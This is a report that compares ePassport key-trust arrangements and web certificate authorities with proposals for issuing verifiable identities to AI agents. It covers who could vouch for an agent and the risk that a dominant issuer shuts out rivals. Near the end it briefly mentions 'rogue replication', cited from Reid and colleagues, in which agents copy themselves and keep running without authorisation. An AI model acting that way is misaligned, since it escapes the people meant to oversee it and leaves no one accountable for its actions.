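A country signing authority has to replace its key pair every three to five years, but the old certificate has to stay valid until the last passport that depends on it expires. If an authority uses a key for five years and its passports are valid for ten, the certificate has to last 15 years. A state on this schedule has about three valid national certificates at any time, and a state that changes its key more often has more.

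States would have to repeat the diplomatic exchange for every new key if there were no other way to vouch for it. The usual solution is a link certificate, in which the old key signs the new one:

- the authority computes ℓ = Sign(sk_old, pk_new) and publishes ℓ with the new key;
- a receiving state that already trusts pk_old computes Verify(pk_old, pk_new, ℓ) and, if the answer is "valid", can accept pk_new.

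In practice the signature also covers the new certificate's other details. The next replacement works the same way, so a state that collected Peru's first key by hand can follow the links from that key to the current one. Under Doc 9303, the issuing state must also notify other states at least 90 days before the change. After issuing the new certificate, it should wait two days before signing anything with the new key, so that the certificate can reach border systems first.

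ICAO points out that if a state revokes an old national certificate, nobody can use the link certificate signed with the matching private key any more. This is because a thief who has the old private key could sign a link to a key of their own, and it would pass the same signature check as the real one. After such a theft, Peru has to deliver its new key by some independent route, much as it did the first time.

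Quantum computers threaten the signature methods that Doc 9303 now specifies, so they could compromise every state's signing keys at once. Hornek reports that ICAO's experts consider passive authentication the most vulnerable part of the system. A sufficiently powerful machine could work out a private key from the public one, so its owner could sign passports and link certificates without stealing the key. No one knows when such a machine will exist, but a passport signed today may be in use for ten years. ICAO is considering several ways to make the transition, including two separate sets of keys, two linked sets, and a complete replacement. States that want to introduce the new keys with link certificates must do so while the old signatures are still hard to forge.

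### The first exchange

States still deal with each other directly, even though they share a common standard and a directory. ICAO explains that a state sends its first national certificate to other states through diplomatic channels because no earlier certificate can be used to verify it. For later certificates and other data, ICAO says most states combine bilateral exchange with downloads from the directory. The bilateral routes include diplomatic couriers, email and websites run by the issuing authority.

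Some of these routes are safer than others, and Doc 9303 lets the receiving state decide which are safe enough. It requires only that the state establish trust in a national certificate "out-of-band", meaning through a channel other than the one that delivered the certificate. For instance, Kenya might download Peru's certificate and then ask a known official at the Peruvian embassy to read out its thumbprint, a short hash of the certificate. An attacker would have to interfere with both the download and the conversation.

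ICAO's example rating scheme for certificates has a middle grade, amber, between green (trusted) and red (untrusted). A certificate is rated amber if it arrived by a known route, such as through a delegate at a standards meeting, but the passport office has nothing to compare it with, so someone could have switched it on the way. The office gives it to the border authority with a warning, and officers watch how it performs. If it then verifies new passports from the issuing state, the office may raise it to green. The office usually withholds red certificates unless the border authority asks for them.

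States can detect a false certificate by watching how it performs, because it would fail on genuine passports. If a criminal had replaced Peru's key with their own, the signatures on genuine Peruvian document signer certificates would not match it, and officers would soon see hundreds of ordinary travellers fail the check. This evidence depends on the sample, though, because three passports from the same smuggling ring could all match the criminal's key.

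An airline could learn about agent issuers in a similar way. D might let agents with an amber issuer hold seats for a few hours, and allow purchases once enough of these bookings had put a real passenger on a plane. But a dishonest issuer can behave well while it is being watched. D could learn from a record of good bookings that the key belongs to whoever has been making them, but not much about what they will do next.

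### Master Lists

Collecting certificates from every issuer is a burden for a small passport office. A Master List lets one state use certificates that another has already collected and checked. According to ICAO, a state exchanges national certificates with others, authenticates them, and signs a list of the ones it trusts. It can then upload the list to the directory for others to use.

Suppose Canada has collected Peru's key from the embassy and included it in a Master List. Kenya has Canada's key but has never dealt with Peru's authority. Kenya can use Canada's key to check that the list is genuine, then take Peru's key from it. This makes trust transitive, because Kenya trusts Canada and so accepts a key that Canada trusts.

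Canada's signature on the list proves only that Canada published it. Kenya must also trust that Canada was careful when it collected the certificates. Kenya could reasonably trust Canadian passports but doubt how Canada collects other states' certificates. If someone had tricked Canada into including a false Peruvian certificate, every state that relied on the list would trust that certificate too.

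Comparing several Master Lists helps if their publishers collected the certificates separately. If five states had all copied Peru's certificate from Canada, their agreement would add no evidence beyond Canada's. In ICAO's example scheme, a certificate that qualifies for green through cross-checks needs at least two. Possible cross-checks include appearing in other Master Lists, a handover in person, and a matching thumbprint on an official website.

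ICAO's directory opened in March 2007, but for years it did not distribute national certificates directly. States obtained them through diplomatic exchange or from the Master Lists of individual states, and ICAO (2016) reported that many had difficulty acquiring them. ICAO began publishing its own Master List in March 2020. Fang Liu, then ICAO's Secretary General, told International Airport Review that member states had "personally delivered" all the certificates in it.

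ICAO still collects national certificates largely by hand. Its *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 24 ceremonies in 2025 for importing these certificates. In 13 of them, a representative deposited the certificate in person in Montreal. At the end of 2025 the list contained 536 certificates from 95 issuers. That is between five and six per issuer, roughly as expected given overlapping keys and the links between them. By 24 September 2026 the list had grown to 597. More than 140 states and other bodies issue ePassports, so a border authority that relied on this list alone at the end of 2025 would have lacked keys for at least 45 of them.

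ICAO signs the list with a key certified by the United Nations, which has a country signing authority because it issues the laissez-passer. The list includes the UN's certificate, but a state can't use that copy to verify the list, since a forger could put a false UN certificate in a false list. ICAO therefore offers to send states the UN certificate on request, so using the list still begins with a bilateral exchange.

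A state that accepts every certificate in ICAO's list without further checks has in effect made ICAO its root. But states don't have to use the list that way. Peru's key remains valid for a state that received it directly, whether or not ICAO lists it. ICAO also tells users to set their own policies for trusting the listed certificates, and it accepts no responsibility for problems caused by certificates that do not conform to the technical standards.

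### How the directory works

ICAO's Public Key Directory distributes document signer certificates, revocation lists and Master Lists. Participants upload their own files and download each other's. Anyone can download the files for free, but according to ICAO only paying members can automate the downloads, which a busy airport would want to do. The directory contains no personal data about travellers. It checks whether uploaded certificates follow the technical rules in Doc 9303, which catches some encoding mistakes before a traveller reaches the border.

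The main benefit of a directory is that participants need fewer connections. Direct exchange among n participants requires a connection for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 5,995 for the 110 participants that ICAO (2026) counted in June. With a directory, each participant needs one connection, or 110 altogether. ICAO's own illustration gives higher figures for direct exchange because it counts each direction separately. Peru sending its files to Kenya and Kenya sending its files to Peru count as two exchanges, so the total is n(n − 1).

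| Parties | Pairs | One-way exchanges without a directory | Uploads and downloads with a directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 16 |
| 110 | 5,995 | 11,990 | 220 |
| 191 | 18,145 | 36,290 | 382 |

ICAO (2016) compared 36,290 direct exchanges among 191 states with just two through the directory. This exaggerates the reduction, because 36,290 is the total for all states and two is presumably the number for each state, one upload and one download. The total through the directory would then be 382, which is still about 99 percent fewer, and the reduction recurs whenever the files change. States must renew their revocation lists at least every 90 days, so 110 parties dealing directly would send each other nearly 48,000 lists a year.

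ICAO's figures cover document signer certificates and revocation lists, which change often, but not the first delivery of a national key. The directory can take over the frequent exchanges because each file has a signature that traces back to a national key, so a receiving state can check the file however it arrived. For the same reason, states don't need to trust the company that runs the directory with much. Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026) announced that the German firm had handed the operation to Netrust after a decade. Neither company could use the directory to create a valid Peruvian document signer certificate, because neither has Peru's private key. An operator could do harm by withholding a new revocation list, but a border system could notice that its current list was out of date.

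The directory makes certificates available, but each receiving state decides whether to trust them. Kenya can download a certificate and decline to use it, perhaps because it finds the issuing state's published security policy too lax. Its neighbour may accept the same certificate.

In a pilot that began in 2021, ICAO also authorised 50 private companies to use the directory's public data to check documents in travel-related processes. It planned to replace the pilot with a paid programme in September 2026. An airline such as D could in principle use the directory's keys to check C's passport. But companies take part only as verifiers, so B can't deposit a key of its own in Montreal.

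### What a copy for agents would need

A shared directory would save even more connections for agents than it does for passports. Passport issuers and verifiers are mostly the same states, while the market for agents might have 1,000 issuers and 50,000 businesses that want to check credentials. Connecting every business directly to every issuer would take 50 million introductions, while connecting them all to a directory would take 51,000. As with passports, though, the directory would reduce only the number of deliveries, and someone would still have to establish who the issuers are. At ICAO's 2025 rate of 24 ceremonies a year, taking in one key from each of 1,000 issuers would take almost 42 years.

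Companies don't have to travel to Montreal, so a faster procedure is possible, but each shortcut gives an impostor a better chance. If every firm that ran an agent signed its own credentials, the list of issuers would soon be too long to check carefully. With a few dozen issuers signing for everybody else, D could examine each of them about as thoroughly as a passport office examines a foreign state, and the issuers would have to examine firms like B.

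Issuers also need to keep the same identity for a long time. Link certificates work well for Peru because the authority that holds the new key is plainly the successor of the one that held the old key. Doc 9303 even has a certificate extension for an authority that changes its name, but companies can change in other ways. If B went bankrupt and a stranger bought its assets, the stranger might get B's signing key too, and could issue a valid link to a new one. D would see an unbroken chain of signatures and no sign that different people were in charge. If B dissolved, nobody would be left to answer messages about its old certificates. Agent credentials that expire within a day would shorten this problem, because D would not have to honour B's old signatures for 15 years, but D would still need to hear about the sale.

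The first exchange of keys is probably the hardest part to copy. States introduced their keys through embassies, couriers and accredited officials, all of which they had long before ePassports, but B has no embassy. If D simply took B's key from B's website, the certificate would get a red rating under ICAO's example scheme, unless D could compare it with something received by a separate route, such as a thumbprint in a signed contract. D can do this for a large partner, but the purpose of the credential is to let D deal with firms it has no contract with. For those firms, D would have to decide whose list of issuers to believe, then rely on the checks somebody else had made.

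## Who could vouch for an AI agent

If D relies on someone else's checks, it needs a reason to trust whoever made them. Border officers rarely have to think about this, because the issuer of a passport is nearly always a state, and states are well suited to the job. ICAO's Assembly has 193 member states, few enough for a passport office to keep a file on each. States hold registers of births, marriages and deaths, so a clerk can compare an application with records that other people made years earlier. They also last, so the state that issues a ten-year passport will very probably still exist when it expires. Finally, states have recognised authority over what they certify, because each decides under its own law who its nationals are.

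This authority is hard to find elsewhere. When Peru signs a statement that a traveller is Peruvian, it is reporting its own decision. A bank might have a more recent address for the traveller, but border officers would not accept its statement about nationality.

States are imperfect issuers. Some have incomplete birth registers, and some refuse passports to their critics. A passport also guarantees less than D might want. Peru is expected to let the traveller back in, but it doesn't pay the traveller's unpaid hotel bill in Nairobi.

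Besides states, ICAO's list of directory participants includes the United Nations, the European Union and the Southern African Development Community, but no companies. Most of the candidates to vouch for AI agents, however, are companies. The table roughly compares them with states.

| Candidate issuer | Few enough to examine? | Records to check against? | Likely to last? | Recognised authority? |
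|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer (A) | Yes | Its own models and customers | The largest, probably | Over its own models |
| Firm running the agent (B) | No | Only its own | Uncertain | Over its own agents |
| Agent's owner (C, if C runs it) | No | None | Uncertain | Over C's own wishes |
| Cloud or identity provider | Yes | Customer accounts, running software | Probably | Inside customers' accounts |
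| Commercial certificate authority | Yes | Companies it has investigated | Probably | For websites, not yet for agents |
| Payment network | Yes | Companies, cards and disputes | Probably | Among firms under its contracts |
| Public registry | Yes | Whatever it collects | Depends on funding | None yet |
| Government | Yes | Companies and residents | Yes | Over companies and residents |

### The parties behind the agent

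Provider A could sign a statement about its own model. If the model runs on A's servers, A knows which version answered each request and which customer's account paid for it. A could truthfully sign a statement that its June model produced a reply for firm B's account, but it would not know whether C had asked for a flight.

A simpler scheme is already in use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that this browser signs each request it sends, and that websites can check the signature with a public key from chatgpt.com. The signature confirms that a request came from ChatGPT. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's access as "intermediary", which means that end users can control it. The signature does not identify the user, so D would not know who wanted the seat. OpenAI adds that at launch the browser cannot sign in to websites or complete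 payments, so it could not yet buy a ticket from D.

If A signed a false model version, D could reasonably hold A liable for the error. But A would be unlikely to accept liability for a wrong booking caused by B's instructions. A also has conflicting interests. It has a reason to be lenient because it earns money from B's requests. If it also sells its own travel assistant, it has a reason to hinder B.

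B knows much more about the booking. It wrote the assistant's instructions, can list the copies that are running, and has C's request on file. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft from an IETF working group, describes a standard way for an operator like B to sign its agents' requests. The operator publishes its keys at a fixed address on its own website, so D can fetch the key and check the signatures.

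B would be vouching for itself, so a fraudster could register a domain name and be signing requests correctly within hours. But B's signature is useful evidence against B. If the assistant holds 40 seats and buys none, the signatures show that the requests came from somebody with B's key, and B has to explain them. D would most like to hold B liable, since B chose the instructions and took C on as a customer. That only helps D if B is a real company with assets, which B's signature can't prove.

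Some customers don't need a firm like B because they run an agent themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026. People have used it to create agents that check in to flights, and no register lists in advance the parties an agent may deal with.

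C could sign for such an agent. A signed request to buy one seat for up to 900 dollars would carry authority, because C knows best what C wants and would owe the fare. But the signature wouldn't show that C is a real person, or that C isn't also signing as a hundred other people. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could confirm only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per person.

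### Companies that check other companies

A cloud or identity provider can see which customer's account an agent belongs to. Microsoft can automatically give an Agent ID to agents created on its platforms, and it requires each agent to have a human sponsor. According to Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026), the sponsor identifies who is responsible for the agent. Certain groups can also be sponsors, including some whose membership changes automatically. This works well for an administrator inside B, who can look up the members, but D would want the name of a company or person that stays the same.

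In the booking, a cloud provider could sign that the process asking for a seat belongs to B's account. The provider could be liable if it confused two customers, but probably not for what B's software bought. It also benefits when customers find leaving difficult. South warns that vendors could develop proprietary identity systems, which would force developers to build a separate integration for each and create several security models with different weaknesses. If B's credential worked only while B rented servers from one company, B could lose its access to D by moving to a cheaper one.

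Commercial certificate authorities know less about the agent but have more practice at checking applicants they don't already know. The agent passport that DigiCert sells can name the agent's human owner, the organisation that owns it and the operations it is permitted to perform. Customers can also publish selected agents in DigiCert's public registry.

Such an authority could independently verify that firm B exists and controls a certain key. But B decides what goes on the list of permitted operations, and the authority's signature would not show that the assistant keeps to it. The authority might agree to compensate D for naming the wrong company, but it would be unlikely to do so for a bad booking. It also has an incentive to be lenient, because B pays its fee and can switch to another authority if the questions become too awkward. The web's certificate system has the same problem.

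Payment networks have come closest to doing what D needs. When an agent provider enrols through an intermediary, Visa requires the provider's legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It also requires either a tax or company number, or identifiers from the bank that handles the provider's card payments. The provider must also join Visa's agent registry so that Visa can check the agent's signature before releasing payment credentials. Visa must approve the move from test data to certification, and then the move to live payments.

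In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents had made live purchases from independent merchants in Europe, including the travel company lastminute.com. More than 30 European card issuers are working with Visa on this. The cardholder approves each transaction with a passkey, a cryptographic login tied to their device. Mastercard's similar service, Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026 for some cardholders at two banks, according to Reid and colleagues.

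Visa could confirm that it had registered B and that C had authorised the payment for the ticket. That covers more of the booking than a cloud provider, a certificate authority or A could confirm. Visa also has rules that bind the banks of both C and D, which provide a way to settle a dispute.

These rules don't necessarily protect C. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, describes a consumer whose agent buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price. Under US rules on electronic payments, the purchase may count as authorised because the consumer gave the agent access. C might be in the same position if B's assistant booked the wrong day. *Who Pays to Unwind It*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, reports that Visa's rules hold cardholders responsible for what their agents do. Visa's approval of B therefore doesn't mean Visa would bear the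 loss. FBT Gibbons found explicit provisions for agent transactions in Visa's rules as of April 2026, but none in Mastercard's public transaction rules.

The scheme also covers only agents that pay by card. An assistant that compares fares or holds a free seat may never make a payment, and one that pays in stablecoins, a type of digital currency, may bypass the card networks. Visa profits from card payments, so it has little reason to vouch for agents that use other methods. It announced its directory of verified agents and merchants alongside a partnership with OpenAI, and says OpenAI's agents would be candidates for the directory. A rival of OpenAI would want to see the admission criteria, though none of this shows favouritism.

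### Governments and public registries

A government could sign that B is a registered company. This is the closest parallel to Peru's statement about its nationals, since B exists as a company only because a registrar registered it. The registrar may also know who B's directors are, but it would know nothing about the assistant or C's flight. If the booking went wrong, D could expect little compensation from the registrar.

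Governments are building digital identity systems, but not for AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues note that the EU's new rules require identity wallets across the Union but target citizens. A government that did issue agent credentials would have its own conflicts of interest. It might want to know which businesses its residents' agents visit, or approve domestic firms faster than foreign ones.

A public registry could be independent of both governments and the companies that sell agents. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) argues that an open network needs a way to decide who may register agents, and that software should be able to check these decisions. Otherwise, each operator has to decide by hand whether to trust a directory's contents. The white paper also proposes limiting directories by subject, so that permission to list manufacturing agents would not cover medical or financial ones.

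A registry's reliability depends on its entry checks. According to South, the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, let any client register with a server and obtain credentials, which made joining easy but created large numbers of anonymous clients. If a registry admitted B on the same terms, D could learn from it only that someone had registered B.

None of these candidates could sign every field of B's credential from its own knowledge. D would learn more from several short statements, each made by the party that knows the fact best: the company registrar on B's existence, B on the assistant's instructions, A on the model, and C, through a bank, on the purchase. With a passport, one state can answer for the whole data page, but here D would have to decide which issuers to believe about which facts.

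### Mature standards and no trusted issuer

Reid and colleagues conclude that the components of agent identity are "mature as standards but no widely trusted issuer exists". These components are W3C's decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, and the cryptography beneath them. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to agents they don't control, and no one can compel those other agents to take part. Many agents therefore have no verifiable identity, and one that cheats someone can return under another name.

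The report compares the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, the free certificate authority for websites, and finds that no single party has the standing or funding to build an equivalent for agents. It suggests that a standards body might build one with government money, but as of August 2026 none had taken this on.

This conclusion comes from a review of the literature and conversations with people in industry, not from a count of the credentials that businesses accept. Visa's directory is a partial exception because merchants and banks already rely on it for live purchases, but its approval is useful only for payments, and mainly to businesses that take Visa cards.

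*InterSAGE* would fill the gap with its global registry, which first enrols developers and checks their signing keys. When B wants an identity card for its assistant, the registry verifies the developer's signature and the code's hash, and confirms who the operator is. It also checks that the permissions B requests are a subset of those the developer declared:

- the condition is S_max ⊆ S_dev, where S_max is the most the agent may ever do and S_dev is the developer's limit;
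- the card is Sign(sk_R, [ID, pk, S_max]), where sk_R is the registry's private key, ID is the agent's identifier and pk is its public key.

If the developer allowed the software only to search and hold seats, B could not obtain a card that let the software buy them. This improves on a list that B writes for itself. The check on the operator is weaker, because *InterSAGE* lets a person prove who they are by logging in with an account at a company such as Google or GitHub. The login shows that the person controls the account, but D wants to know whether there is a company it could sue.

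*InterSAGE* is only a design, and a trusted organisation would still have to run the registry. The paper also allows for a federation of registries, perhaps run by businesses, cloud providers and open communities. A stolen registry key would then affect fewer agents, but the registries would have to agree to recognise one another.

*AgentDID* instead lets anyone create an identifier. The agent's controller generates two key pairs, one for administration and one for daily use, and records the identifier on a blockchain, a ledger maintained by many computers. In tests on an Ethereum test network, this took seconds and cost less than a dollar. No company can refuse to give C's agent an identifier, and C can keep it when changing cloud providers.

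An identifier is only a name, so the agent still needs credentials from issuers who have examined it. In *AgentDID*, the verifier checks every issuer against its own list of trusted issuers, which D would have to compile. The paper's title calls the method "trustless", and it does remove the need to trust whoever hands out identifiers, but its security model still assumes that the issuers who vouch for agents do their work correctly.

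### An agent with no provider

Suppose C runs a travel assistant at home on an open-weight model, which anybody can download. No provider sees its requests, and there is no firm B. Reid and colleagues point out that self-hosted agents like this have no issuer comparable to a commercial platform. Their position resembles that of a stateless person, whom no state regards as its national.

An outsider would have difficulty certifying the model. *AgentDID* proposes that an issuer send the agent a fresh prompt and look for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the model's software adds to its text. Adding the pattern requires a private parameter, but detecting it requires only a public one. The issuer would learn little from this test, because the agent can't pass if C doesn't have the private parameter, and if C does have it, C could probably add the same watermark to text from a different model.

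The passport system has a partial solution for people in a similar position. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, the state where a refugee lawfully lives issues a travel document. That state undertakes to readmit the holder while the document is valid, without claiming them as a national. Doc 9303 has separate codes for refugees and stateless persons in the nationality field, so border systems can read these documents like any other.

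The United Nations issues its laissez-passer to its own officials, whom it knows because it employs them, and its member states have agreed by treaty to accept it. The laissez-passer is a poor model for C's agent, which has no such employer. It is closer to B's case, because B could vouch for an assistant that works for it. However, no treaty obliges D to accept B's word.

The refugee document suggests a better approach for C's agent. An issuer could leave the model field empty and vouch for C instead. A bank or a government wallet might sign a statement that an identified adult controls the agent's key and accepts responsibility for its purchases. That could be enough for one refundable ticket, since D already sells tickets to people without asking which browser they use. D could no longer block agents whose model has a known flaw, so it might reasonably set a lower spending limit.

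Vouching for people also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing each person at most one root credential and linking all of that person's agents to it. They concede that the usual checks, such as state documents, phone numbers and credit cards, are not easy to scale. Linking agents this way would make honest customers easier to track.

The comparison with refugees has limits. States give refugees documents because refugees need to travel and cannot get papers elsewhere. The case for C's agent rests on C's freedom to use software that no company controls, and D may weigh that freedom against the risk of fraud. The case is weaker still for an agent whose owner has disappeared. Reid and colleagues discuss "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves and keep running without anyone's authorisation. Nobody could promise to take back such an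 agent or pay for its bookings, so D should refuse to deal with it.

### When an issuer refuses a rival

Suppose that A's credentials become the only ones most airlines accept, and A stops issuing them for assistants that use rival models. B switches to a rival's cheaper model and can no longer book with D, although the assistant behaves exactly as before. A high fee or a three-month wait for the credential could have the same effect as an outright refusal.

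The market is concentrated enough to make this plausible. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes the AI agents sector as highly concentrated around OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Businesses are also restricting outside agents. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that Amazon has repeatedly changed its site's rules to bar AI agents from its store data and that eBay has banned "buy-for-me agents". According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*, Amazon has sued Perplexity over a browser agent that makes purchases for users, while developing its own agent that buys from other retailers.

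The companies that turned agents away in these cases were shops, not credential issuers. A shop can have good reasons, such as preventing fraud or limiting the load on its servers, and a customer can go to another shop. An issuer that every airline relied on could shut B out of all of them at once. With both shops and issuers, the risk is that a company with its own agent decides whether competing agents may take part. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a similar "risk of self-preferencing" when a platform supplies the shopping agent.

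Competition law offers some protection. Rinehart reports that the European Commission has opened an antitrust investigation into Meta over restrictions on rival chatbots in WhatsApp. But a small firm can run out of money before an investigation ends. A white paper by ICLE, a law and economics think tank, quotes the Commission as saying that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, can't deal with every competition problem in AI.

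One remedy is for D to accept several issuers, so that B can apply elsewhere. This weakens A's control but also gives impostors more chances. Suppose D accepts any of 20 issuers, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of approving a certain impostor. If the impostor applies to all 20, the chance of obtaining at least one credential is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If D required credentials from two issuers, the chance would fall to about 1.7 percent, but honest firms would have to pay for two investigations. In practice, the same forged papers might fool several issuers, so requiring a second credential would help less than it does in this example.

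A right of appeal would help B without adding issuers. A would have to publish its criteria and give reasons for a refusal, and someone outside A would review the decision. The review would need to be quick, because B could lose its customers while it waits. During the appeal, B might keep a limited credential that lets its assistant search and hold seats but not buy. The reviewer must be able to uphold a refusal, because some applicants are fraudulent and an issuer that has to accept everyone is no use to D.

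A public body could also accredit the issuers. It would examine a few dozen of them instead of thousands of agent firms. It could require issuers to carry insurance, treat rivals' agents on the same terms as their own, and separate the staff who issue credentials from those who sell agents. Accreditation would give private issuers some of the recognised authority that states have, and give businesses like D a list of accredited issuers to start from.

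An accreditor in Canada has no authority in Kenya, so accreditation does not settle which issuers are trusted across borders. Following the passport model, each country could publish its own list of accredited issuers and decide which foreign lists to accept. If D's country did not accept the list that included B's issuer, D would again have to investigate that issuer or turn B's customers away.

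## Trust systems already run by private bodies

Airline D already depends on a list of accredited private issuers, though not for AI agents. When a customer opens D's website, the browser checks that the company that signed the site's certificate is on a list drawn up by another company. No treaty gave either company this job. Card payments, telephone calls and some driving licences rely on similar lists, so these systems test in practice whether private bodies can do what states do for passports.

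### Who decides which web authorities count

A web certificate lets a browser tell a genuine website from an impostor's copy. Most of the authorities that sign these certificates are companies. Each major browser maker keeps a root store, a list of the authorities whose top-level keys its software accepts as trust anchors.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the terms on which Chrome trusts certificate authorities. Google includes an authority only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk, and acts at its "sole discretion". An authority must undergo a full outside audit at least once a year, report incidents publicly even if they seem harmless, and normally answer Google's questions within 14 days.

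Some of these terms resemble the passport rules. From September 2027 Chrome will generally accept at most two root certificates per owner, while ICAO requires a single authority per state. When an authority replaces a root key, it must use the old key to sign a certificate for the new one, much as with a passport link certificate. Google also has rules for the sale of an authority, which the passport system doesn't need because states aren't sold. The authority must normally give 30 days' notice and "MUST NOT assume trust is transferable", so a buyer who acquired it and its signing key would still have to satisfy Google. An agent scheme would need the same rule, in case firm B's key passed to a new owner in a bankruptcy.

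Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common minimum rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. A new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records the vote on Apple's proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes. Among the authorities, 25 voted in favour, including Visa, which takes part as a certificate issuer. None voted against and five abstained. Among the browser makers, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour.

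Browser makers have a stronger position than the certificate authorities, although either group can formally block a rule. Google can add stricter terms for Chrome on its own, and an authority that Chrome rejects has little to sell to a public website.

### Any authority can vouch for any site

Only Peru's national authority can vouch for a Peruvian passport, but a web browser accepts a website's certificate if it traces back to any key in the browser's root store (its list of trusted keys).

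A careless authority on the list can sign a false certificate for D's domain, even if D buys its own certificate from the most careful one.

Hackers exploited this in 2011 by breaking into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, gives the interim findings of the security firm Fox-IT, which Prins headed. The main events were:

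- 17 June: the hackers leave their earliest known traces on DigiNotar's servers.
- 10 July: they create a false certificate for Google's websites.
- 19 to 27 July: DigiNotar discovers and revokes 332 false certificates, but misses this one.
- 4 August: use of the Google certificate begins to rise quickly.
- 27 August: the fraud comes to light after Chrome warns a user in Iran.
- 29 August: DigiNotar revokes the certificate.

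Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates, including ones in the names of Facebook, Twitter, the CIA and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service. DigiNotar's servers had received requests from about 300,000 internet addresses to check whether the Google certificate was still valid, and more than 99 percent of those addresses were in Iran. The attackers could have read these users' email and copied the login cookies that open a mailbox without a password.

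DigiNotar had no record of the Google certificate, so it could not have revoked the certificate before somebody else found it. Its status service returned "good" for unknown serial numbers until DigiNotar changed this setting on 1 September.

Chrome detected the fraud because Google had built into the browser a list of the authorities that could sign for Google's sites. This is close to the passport rule. In the comments on Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*, Daniel Veditz of Mozilla conceded that this worked but objected that "hardcoding doesn't scale". A border system needs the keys of about 140 issuers, whereas a browser would need an entry for every website.

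An outside firm regularly audited and tested DigiNotar's security, and the company kept its signing servers in a well-protected room. But the servers were all on one Windows network, so a single weak password gave access to all of them. According to SecurityWeek's account of Fox-IT's final report, the attackers controlled all eight servers and altered log files to cover their tracks. An accreditor of agent issuers would face the same problem, because an audit can miss a weak password.

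### Expulsion and its costs

Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its root store within days of the news. It complained that DigiNotar had known about some of the false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for its own browser add-ons site. Nobody knew how many more existed.

At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued under a government programme. The exemption lasted a few days, until the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance. The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, acted later than the private accreditors. Its *Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener* (2011) ended DigiNotar's registration from 14 September.

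A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Its parent company, VASCO (2011), expected to lose $3.3 million to $4.8 million, not counting possible claims. That is $11 to $16 for each internet address that had queried the Google certificate. The people whose email was at risk had no contract with DigiNotar, and most had probably never heard of it.

Ken Dawber, one of Mozilla's readers, objected that the company had acted as judge, jury and executioner, and that DigiNotar's innocent customers suffered too. Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that keeping it would endanger far more people than removing it. This is a good answer in an emergency, when attackers are using an unknown number of false certificates, but a weaker one in a slow compliance dispute, when there is time for somebody outside the browser maker to review the decision.

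### Public logs

The DigiNotar break-in led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains how it works. An authority submits each certificate to several independent logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs. Since June 2026 Google has required authorities in Chrome's root store to log every web certificate before they issue it.

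A log stores its entries in a tree of hashes. The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains at the top. To prove that a certificate is among n entries, the operator supplies about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the top hash, so anyone who had kept a copy of the earlier top hash could detect the tampering.

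The logs don't stop an authority from signing a false certificate, and somebody still has to read them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Fina said the certificates were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign of an attack.

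Cloudflare runs its own logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but it missed these for 18 months. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates that named a numerical address, and there were too many entries for its staff to review by hand. Outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025, and Cloudflare mishandled their first two reports. Cloudflare also admits the discovery was lucky, since most software that uses this service doesn't require certificates to be in a log.

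Fina was in Microsoft's root store but not in those of Google, Apple or Mozilla. No single body accredits certificate authorities for the web, so some people's software can accept a false certificate that other people's software rejects.

If agent issuers had to log their credentials, firm B could search the logs for any that named it without its consent. Given Cloudflare's experience, a small firm would probably have to pay someone to monitor the logs.

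### When an authority is too big to remove at once

Browser makers find a large authority much harder to expel. In January 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of the web's valid certificates, according to Google. Two years later Google's engineers began to investigate reports that Symantec had failed to check certificates properly. The number of certificates in question grew from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec had also let at least four other organisations issue certificates without supervising them adequately.

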